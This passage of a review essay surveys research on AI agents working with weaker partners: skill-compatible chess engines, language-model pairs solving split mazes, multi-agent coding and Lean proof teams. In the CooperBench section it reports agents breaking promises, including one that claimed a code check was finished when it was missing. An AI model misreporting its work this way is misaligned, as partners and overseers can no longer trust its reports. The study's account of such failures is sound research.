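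The robot can still learn from results. If tasks regularly turn out better when its partner overrules it than its planner predicted was possible, it should treat her corrections as evidence about the plan. The table-carrying robot should have treated a refusal the same way.

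## A strong chess engine with a weak partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) study what a strong player should do when, unlike the household robot, it already knows how weak its partner is. They put two chess programs of very different strength on the same side, where they share the goal of winning. The strong program's best moves often lead to positions that the weak one can't handle, so the researchers built "skill-compatible" engines, whose moves a weaker partner can follow up successfully. These engines lose badly to the original strong program in ordinary chess but beat it when each side includes a weak player.

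### Two games for a mixed pair

The strong program is Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela is far stronger than any human. The weak program is Maia 1100, which learned from human games to predict the move a person would make. The number is an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, and 1100 is the level of a weaker club player. A player rated *d* points above the opponent should score

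1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a win, so a lead of 100 points is worth about 64 per cent.

A strong engine with a shallow search would have been a simpler weak partner, but a poor substitute for a person. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish with limited search depth. The shallow versions lost more often, but their moves were no more typical of weak players than of strong ones.

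The first game is a tag team in which a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. The partners can't discuss a plan, and neither knows who will move next. In the second game, hand and brain, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The opposing side is also a pair, Leela and a Maia. Hamade and colleagues replace Leela on one side with the engine they want to test. If that engine were another copy of Leela, the two sides would be identical and each would score 50 per cent on average.

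### Why the best move can be the wrong one

An engine's evaluation of a move assumes excellent play afterwards. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how often a player would live up to that assumption. He applies the noisily rational model to the two best moves, so the chance of finding the better one depends on Δ, the gap in value between them:

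p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Δ₀ is the smallest gap the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets it at one pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. He then multiplies the player's chances of getting each move right along the engine's preferred line, including the opponent's replies, which the player also has to foresee. By this calculation, beginners have roughly a one in a hundred chance of getting eight half-moves in a row right in typical positions.

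That figure overstates the trouble, because missing the best move hardly matters if the second best is almost as good. Multiplying the chance of a miss by the size of the gap gives a better idea of the cost:

| The best move is better by | Beginner finds it | Beginner's average loss, in pawns | Expert's average loss, in pawns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 pawns | 51% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 pawn | 73% | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
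| 3 pawns | 95% | 0.14 | below 0.001 |

By this formula, a beginner loses most when the right move is better by about a pawn, a difference that is large enough to matter but easy to miss. The expert loses almost nothing in any of the three cases. An engine that judges positions by how well it would play them itself therefore has no reason to avoid positions like the one in the middle row, and may lead its partner into them.

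Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found signs of this error in a different kind of team. A stronger Maia, rated 1900, and a version of Leela of about the same strength each proposed a move, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two proposals. The table gives the team's score over 1,000 games against Stockfish:

| Who chose the move | Score |
| --- | --- |
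| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Strong engine as manager, shallowest search | 47.8% |
| Strong engine as manager, best result with deeper search | 50.1% |
| Manager trained on the team's own results | 54.4% |

The strong engine, at its deepest search, would have scored 94.2 per cent playing its own moves. As a manager, it barely improved with depth, probably because it evaluated each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained manager received only the position, not the proposed moves, and learned which player tended to do better for the team there. But its advantage disappeared when Shoresh and Loewenstein made the partners less equal. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the engine manager did better than the trained one, and with the two strongest Leelas, neither manager's team beat Leela playing alone.

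### Three ways to allow for the partner

Hamade and colleagues try three remedies. The first, TREE, changes Leela's search. Leela normally explores the continuations that it rates as promising for both sides. TREE uses Maia's predicted moves in the search tree, so a brilliant plan scores lower if it depends on a move Maia would never play.

The second, EXP, looks only a short way ahead and averages over who might move. Here is how that could work in the tag team, with invented winning chances for two candidate moves:

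| Who plays the opponents' reply, then who plays next for the engine's side | Sharp move | Quiet move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, then the engine | 60 | 56 |
| Leela, then Maia | 30 | 54 |
| Maia, then the engine | 80 | 62 |
| Maia, then Maia | 50 | 60 |
| **Average** | 55 | 58 |

An ordinary engine evaluates only the top row, where everybody plays well, so it chooses the sharp move. Because the coin is fair, EXP gives all four rows equal weight and chooses the quiet move.

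The same idea applies in hand and brain. Suppose Leela's top choice is a rook move with a 70 per cent chance of winning. If told to move a rook, Maia plays that move 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise plays a rook move with a 40 per cent chance. Saying "rook" therefore gives a 49 per cent chance of winning (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40). If any bishop move Maia is likely to play gives a 55 per cent chance, the brain should say "bishop", even though the best move is with a rook.

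The third remedy, ATT, is joint training. Hamade and colleagues retrain Leela in games where it shares a side with the weak partner, so it learns from the results which positions the pair can win. They train one version for each of the two games. ATT doesn't need to predict Maia's moves while it plays, but it needs a partner like Maia during training.

### What the engines won and lost

Each figure is the tested engine's win share, which is its wins plus half its draws, as a percentage of games. In the first two columns, the engine partners with Maia 1100 against Leela and another Maia. In the last column, the tag-team version of each engine plays ordinary chess against Leela alone.

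| Engine in the strong seat | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREE | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| EXP | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| ATT | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |

EXP scored 66.5 per cent in the tag team, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points under the Elo formula. In ordinary chess it scored 14 per cent, which corresponds to a deficit of about 315 points. The version of ATT trained for hand and brain scored only 4.5 per cent in ordinary chess.

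The results against Leela alone are one of two controls, and they rule out the possibility that the new engines are simply better at chess. TREE's collapse makes sense because it plans for moves Maia would choose, and Leela punishes plans that depend on weak replies.

The other control replaces the strong engine with a second Maia, to test whether any engine that is weaker, or that plays like its partner, would work better with Maia than Leela does. Two Maias scored only 7.5 per cent in the tag team and 27.5 per cent in hand and brain, so the strong partner's skill is still valuable, provided it is used to reach positions the pair can manage. The two Maias probably did less badly in hand and brain because the weak partner makes every move there, which leaves less for a strong partner to contribute.

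In chess, the engine can usually choose among many playable moves, so it can give up a little theoretical value and still use its strength. This is a better compromise than the one in Wall of Fire, where the expert avoided conflict by adopting the novice's plan.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

In these games, the engine can do well in two ways. It can help its own Maia by leaving it positions where it makes fewer costly mistakes, or it can trick the opposing Maia into making more of them. Hamade and colleagues measure both skills, along with indirect effects, and the distinction matters because tricking an opponent is not cooperation.

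The two aims can favor different moves. In the invented example above, an engine that aimed only to help would assume that the opponents reply well and that its own side may not. It would compare the top two rows, where the quiet move wins by 55 to 45. An engine that aimed only to trick would assume the reverse and compare the first and third rows, where the sharp move wins by 70 to 59.

Hamade and colleagues also tested engines that pursued one aim alone. Pure tricking scored 62.5 per cent and pure helping 57.0, so each works without the other. The helping score is more relevant to two agents that share a task and have no weak opponent to exploit. It is a gain of seven points over Leela, a good deal smaller than the headline result.

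### A move that a weaker player can continue

Hamade and colleagues suggest a behavioural test, which counts a strong agent's move as interpretable if a weaker agent can find a suitable way to follow it up. The strong agent doesn't have to say anything, and one can measure interpretability by handing the position to the weaker agent and seeing how well it continues. Most other accounts of interpretability are about whether someone can understand the reasons for a decision.

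Under this definition, whether a move is interpretable depends on the partner who has to continue from it. The expert's first step into the fire was interpretable to a planner that looks five moves ahead but not to one that looks only two. The definition seems right for teamwork, where this particular partner has to be able to carry on.

But a player can follow up a move without knowing its purpose. A simple exchange of pieces may leave a position that is easy to play, even if the weaker player still thinks the exchange was a blunder. The test also assumes that the partner is willing to continue. A person who understands a plan well enough to carry it out may still refuse because she thinks it is wrong.

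Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, apply much the same test to language models. They cut off the written reasoning of 12 models at various points and asked weaker models to finish the problem. Models that solved more problems themselves tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the weaker models, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for the usefulness of its reasoning, but the third most accurate ranked first, so the tendency has large exceptions.

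### Moves without a short explanation

Model reconciliation, in which Leela would explain its moves instead of changing them, would not help Maia because Maia, like the novice in Wall of Fire, has no false belief to correct. Hamade and colleagues make the more basic objection that a good move in a complicated position may have no short explanation beyond the search that found it.

They relate this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes. But a proof that a chess move wins has to cover every possible reply, so it may be too large for a weaker player to read.

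However, a partner doesn't need a proof. An explanation such as "your king will be safer" can be enough, even if it leaves out most of the variations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether language models can find such explanations. For each of 100 positions, they showed a model several boards that could arise after the engine's best move and several that could arise after a weaker one. The model had to name a feature that separated the two groups. They then checked the feature on new boards, including some where the player made the best move but later squandered the advantage.

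Those last boards showed that many explanations were superficial. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the examples, but the pawn was still there after the advantage had gone. Each feature's score was its accuracy on the group of new boards where it did worst. When asked directly, eight models averaged between 3 and 17 per cent. Press and Golubev then had the models collect features that are generally more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and choose from them. The averages rose to between 17 and 30 per cent.

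The explanations may exist despite these low scores, because much of the difficulty was in choosing the right idea for the position. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best feature offered by any of the eight models, the average would have been 66 per cent. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and chose the one from the stock 60 per cent of the time, though with so few questions the true figure could be an even split.

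Some of what an engine knows may also be lost when it is put into words. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a language model to work with Leela on tasks such as commentary and predicting human moves. One received Leela's advice as text. The other also received a translation of Leela's internal state into a form the model could process directly, and it did better throughout training. Using a larger language model didn't close the gap. But the text was only a list of top moves with their probabilities and values, and a fuller description might have conveyed more of what the list left out.

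Examples may help a weaker player learn ideas that can't be explained in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge and turned them into practice positions. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying them. So a weaker partner can sometimes learn a stronger one's ideas, but the grandmasters had exceptional skill and time to study, and a club player in the middle of a game has neither.

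### When the weak partner is a person

Maia 1100 plays on from whatever position it gets. It never judges its partner incompetent, and it can't decide to stop cooperating. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) found that people can do both. In the study, 21 club players with ratings from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with a Maia rated 1500. They knew their partner was an AI but not how strong it was, and before every move they could choose whether to be the hand or the brain.

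They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Even so, they rated the partner an average of 3 out of 6 for trust and 2.4 for cohesion, meaning how much they felt part of a team. In interviews, they gave all three readings of a surprising move. Some thought the AI was weak. One became convinced it was playing badly on purpose. Another kept relying on it because the "AI might see something longer than I did".

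These beliefs changed how people played. After an early move lost a knight, one player took the role of brain to limit which pieces the AI could misplay. Another chose to be the hand on a turn when a piece was under attack, to see whether the AI would choose it. This is a sensible way to test a partner, but it only works when the player already knows the right answer.

Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes an early version of the study with eight players and gives three reasons why they didn't feel part of a team. The AI's moves didn't match what they had in mind, it gave them no feedback, and choosing a role every turn was tiring. A skill-compatible engine might reduce the mismatch because it allows for what its partner is likely to do next, but it could still convey a plan only by naming a piece.

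The comparison with Hamade and colleagues has limits. The AI in the human study imitated an average club player and was the weaker partner for some participants. None of the participants played with TREE, EXP or ATT, so the study can't show whether people would trust such an engine more than Leela. The study also had no group with human partners, who might have received low ratings too, since most participants had rarely played hand and brain.

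### Who does the adjusting

In the engine study, only the strong side adapts. That is reasonable when the weak partner can't change, but it requires good information about the partner. TREE and EXP both rely on a model of how Maia plays, and in this study that model was Maia itself. With a human partner, they would have to rely on a prediction of the person's moves. Such predictions are easier to get in chess than in most fields. *Chessformer* (2026) describes successors to the original Maia that predict moves across a range of skill levels, as well as work on predicting the moves of individual players. Chess models can learn from millions of recorded games, but a household robot has no comparable record of people like its owner.

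Unlike Maia, some partners can learn. Quiet positions give the pair its best chance in the current game, but a partner who never has to play sharp positions may not learn to handle them. A chess engine might therefore have reason to risk losing a game by allowing a sharp position, like the robot that failed on purpose while clearing the table. One could retrain ATT with partners that adapt, as Biswas and colleagues did with their cooking agents. Otherwise, an engine trained only with Maia 1100 might keep avoiding sharp positions long after its partner had learned to play them.

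## Language models of unequal strength working on one task

Leela and Maia had no way to discuss a move, but two language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) can explain a plan, question it or object to it in ordinary English. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 models solved mazes alone and in pairs. Nearly all of them did worse with a partner than alone, even when the partner was a copy of the same model.

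### A maze that neither partner can see whole

Each maze was a six-by-six grid with walls on about 30 per cent of its cells. Each partner got a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. Both partners had to agree to every move, they could make only one move at a time, and stepping into a wall ended the game. They could write whatever they liked, so they also had to work out how to refer to the cells. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

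Davidson and colleagues had each model solve a maze alone with the full map, alone with both partial maps, with a copy of itself, and with a different model. A model with both partial maps must combine the same information as a pair does, but without a conversation. If it does worse when paired with a copy of itself, the likely cause is the cooperation.

The score for each attempt was

(a − b) / a,

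where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps, a pair that stops two steps short scores 0.75, and a pair that ends up ten steps from the goal scores −0.25.

About half the models scored almost perfectly when working alone with the full map. Splitting the map lowered scores for about a third of the models, and pairing each model with a copy of itself lowered scores for nearly all of them. Individual strength poorly predicted the size of the drop. Grok 3 averaged 0.41 with its copy, while the smaller Grok 3 mini averaged 0.90. GPT-5's score barely dropped, to 0.99.

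The mixed pairs included two OpenAI models, the stronger o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, both of which could solve mazes alone:

| Speaks first | Speaks second | Average score | Mazes solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

A stronger partner helped here, unlike in Wall of Fire, where the mixed team did worse than two novices. But some mixed pairs scored lower than either model did with a copy of itself. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first to Grok 3, the pair averaged 0.16 and solved no mazes, while each model scored about 0.4 with its copy.

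o3 did worse with GPT-4.1 mini than with a copy of itself, even though it could refuse any bad move. By refusing, it could stop the pair from moving into a wall, but it couldn't make its partner agree to a good move.

### What the first message settles

In one conversation, o3 began by sending its half of the map with numbered rows and columns. It explained the symbols, gave the positions of the start and the goal, and asked what its partner could see. It also proposed a first move, "Down to (1,0)", which showed that the row number came first, since a step down changes the row. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols in its opening message but proposed no coordinate system and didn't clearly state the pair's starting position.

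When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style. It still suggested coordinates, but it now looked for the next good step instead of trying to put the whole map together. GPT-4.1 mini also copied o3, adopting the row and column numbers that o3 had introduced.

Psychologists use the term "grounding" for this kind of checking, in which partners make sure they use words and references in the same way. Davidson and colleagues rated grounding in conversations from 53 pairings by whether the partners agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings that did more grounding scored higher on the task, with a correlation of 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and the others averaged 0.47. But planning ahead brought no measurable benefit to pairs that had done no grounding, which makes sense because they were planning a route through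 cells they couldn't see.

These are correlations, and stronger models tend both to check more and to navigate better. The link between grounding and scores remained after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model strength, but the relay experiment described below gives better evidence of causation because it changes who sends the first message.

### When the same numbers mean different cells

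One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 went wrong because the agents ordered coordinates differently. The first agent put the row first without saying so. Its map showed an open cell at row 1, column 2, so it reported that (1,2) was open. The second agent put the column first, so it read (1,2) as column 1, row 2, where its own map showed a wall.

To the second agent, it looked as if its partner had just called a wall an open path. Comparing the start and goal coordinates wouldn't have exposed the confusion, because (1,1) and (5,5) refer to the same cells whichever coordinate comes first. The first agent had also made a real mistake by reporting (2,1) as open when that cell was hidden on its map. The second agent therefore had no easy way to tell the true statement that looked false from the unfounded one.

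When partners talk, a claim may look wrong only because the listener has misunderstood it. An agent that overlooks this may lose confidence in a partner whose map and plan are both fine. Checking is easy, though, since saying "row 1, column 2" once would have been enough.

Another pair recovered from a disagreement. Grok 3 mini proposed a move from (1,2) to (2,2), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini went over the information each had about the cells and asked whether Gemini agreed, rather than giving in or just repeating its proposal. Gemini noticed its mistake, and they carried on.

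GPT-4.1 handled a similar situation less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash had misread its own map and reported that (3,2) was open. When GPT-4.1 shared its map, Gemini wrongly corrected it, and GPT-4.1 accepted the correction while advising caution. In both conversations, the mistaken partner sounded as sure as the correct one. By rechecking the individual cells, Grok 3 mini could settle the matter without first deciding which of them was the better navigator.

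### Who disagrees, and about what

About half of the conversations that Davidson and colleagues analysed contained a disagreement. Disagreement was less likely when both partners were the same model (odds ratio 0.60). If two different models disagree in 66 per cent of conversations, that ratio implies 54 per cent for comparable pairs of identical models. When identical models did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to argue over strategy or wording.

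When the second speaker was a strong model rather than a medium one, the odds that a disagreement was about strategy or wording were 61 per cent higher. The exact figure is uncertain because the two models that labelled the conversations agreed only moderately on which disputes belonged in this category.

Pairs seemed to disagree less often when a weak model spoke first, though this could be chance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that weak models are more compliant. If so, a lack of disagreement is a poor sign of good teamwork, because neither partner may be checking the other's claims.

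### A strong opening or a late rescue

Davidson and colleagues then swapped models mid-conversation, a method they call relay inference. In one version, o3 started a conversation with a weak model, and a second copy of the weak model replaced o3 after two, four, six or eight messages. In the other, two copies of the weak model started the conversation, and o3 later replaced one of them.

A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message can't have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote it. It supplied a way of describing the maze, and after that the weak models mostly had to follow instructions. Unlike Hamade and colleagues' chess engine, o3 had not been trained with weaker partners.

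The rescue worked less well the longer the weak models had already talked. Davidson and colleagues think o3 picked up their habits, as it did when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first. A rescuer also starts from the position the weak models left, so it may have to undo several bad moves, each with its partner's consent, and it can't undo a step into a wall.

So when a strong model is too expensive to use throughout, the evidence favours using it at the start. But an opening message has this much influence because a weak partner copies it, and the partner would probably copy a confused message too.

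### Two programmers who cannot see each other's work

Agents can go wrong in more ways when working on a large computer program than in a maze. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. For example, one might change how the program saves images while the other added backups to the same part of the code. The two features were always compatible, but their reference solutions made conflicting edits in 77 per cent of tasks.

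Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on its own copy of the program, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed all of them.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

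The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but had no significant effect on success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines and kept to it, but they never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

Early plans were again associated with better results. Edits conflicted in 29 per cent of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first message, and in 52 per cent otherwise.

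Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out why they had failed:

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong expectations of the partner | 42% | An agent heard where its partner would add code, then worked as if that code wouldn't exist. |
| Broken promises | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it finished, but it was missing from the merged program. |
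| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

Both partners in these pairs ran on the same model, so unequal ability can't explain the failures. Neither agent could see what the other had done. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes this problem worse, a hypothesis they call the "trust paradox". A model learns to be wary of claims it can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead it. But it also can't check a partner's report about the partner's own copy of the program.

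The broken promises show that the wariness is often justified. Successful pairs made more specific promises, for instance by dividing a file at a particular line or by offering two complete plans and asking the partner to pick one. An agent that knows it may edit only lines 1 to 50 has less need to judge its partner's competence.

### Averaging away the expert

Nobody told the agents in these pairs which of them was better at the task. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams that did know. Teams of four small models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire at sea. One member had received the reasoning behind the official ranking. The team talked for four rounds and then voted.

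On the Moon task, the team's error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82 per cent larger when they did. The figures for the fire at sea were 56 and 59 per cent. On a third task, choosing a student president, knowing who the expert was reduced the gap from 99 to 74 per cent. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

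The conversations suggest that this happens because teams compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one, a teammate wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused because the crew would land on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another member then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon and president tasks, and teams that deferred to the expert more did better.

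Suppose the correct rank for an item is 13th. In a team of four, the expert ranks it 13th and the other three rank it 5th. If they average their answers, they rank it 7th, which is six places off. In a team of eight with one expert, the average is 6th because the expert's answer has less weight. Pappu and colleagues also found that larger teams fell further behind their expert.

The same averaging also protects a team from a bad member. If the right place is 5th and a saboteur says 13th, a team of four again settles on 7th, which this time is only two places off. In experiments, a single saboteur barely worsened the teams' results. A team that always followed whoever claimed to be the expert would lack this protection. Compromise is therefore a reasonable policy when claims of expertise are easy to fake, but a poor one when the team has good evidence of who knows more.

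Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on five sets of exam questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Best single model | Team without a hint | Team told who is best on each question | Always choosing the right member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
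| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

They report losses of 6 to 41 per cent compared with the best member. Those figures compare a team that had no hint to the last column, which no single model could reach. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost at most two points on four of the five sets, all but mathematics. Each set had only 100 questions, so differences that small could be chance.

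Teams given the hint beat the best single model on four sets. But the hint was unusually good, because the researchers used the members' actual answers to work out who was best on each question. A team that always followed it would have matched the last column. On the hardest questions, the hint gained the teams 8 of the 19.5 points available. So these models defer to a better-informed member, but often not enough.

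### A thousand agents and a proof checker

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. By the autumn of 2026, developers were running much larger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

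One agent led and 999 helped. The lead divided the work, and the helpers checked with it about unclear tasks. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs separately, then submitted them to a common version, where a grader checked them. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

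Organisation can matter a great deal, as it did in that earlier proof, which dozens of agents and a researcher had finished in September. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed how the statements depended on each other and which were ready to work on. The later team managed with an ordinary database, but it also had a newer model and some ready-made results, so its success alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from better teamwork.

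In October, Axiom Math completed a larger project with dozens of agents. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents for 24 days, starting from a blueprint of the whole argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have since published the blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

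Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) helps explain why such projects can work while two programmers struggle. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, giving a clear request and getting back a definite result. A request to prove a particular statement is extremely clear. Agents still have trouble working as equals with their own aims and no clear hierarchy.

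### What the checker leaves to judge

Lean removes much of the need to trust a partner's work. If a proof passes Lean's check, another agent can build on it without knowing who wrote it or judging whether the argument looks sensible. A weak agent can safely use a result from a much stronger one even if it couldn't have found or followed the proof. Most chess positions offer no comparable way to verify a partner's move.

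The agents also learn the grader's verdict while they are still working, so the grader's check would expose a helper who wrongly announced a finished proof. The programmers in CooperBench had no access to the final tests and couldn't run their partner's code, so a false report of finished work could mislead a partner until the end.

But Lean doesn't show whether a statement is worth proving. A lead might divide a theorem into ten parts, and a helper might believe that three of them won't help prove it. Proving those three would not settle the disagreement, because a true result can still be useless. If the helper fails to prove a part, the lead has to work out whether the helper isn't good enough, the statement is false, or the helper needed a result that nobody assigned.

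Central direction settles who decides in such a dispute, so the team avoids the deadlock of Narrow Tunnel. But if a helper plans better than the lead, the team may follow the worse plan. All 1,000 agents in Anthropic's team ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't test how a lead and its helpers would cope with very different abilities.

Both projects also worked on theorems that mathematicians had already proved, which left fewer plans to argue about. But Axiom's agents couldn't simply follow the published proof. Most of the errors they exposed were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose published proof was flawed. Lean could expose the flaw regardless of the author's reputation, but the team still had to choose another way to prove the theorem.
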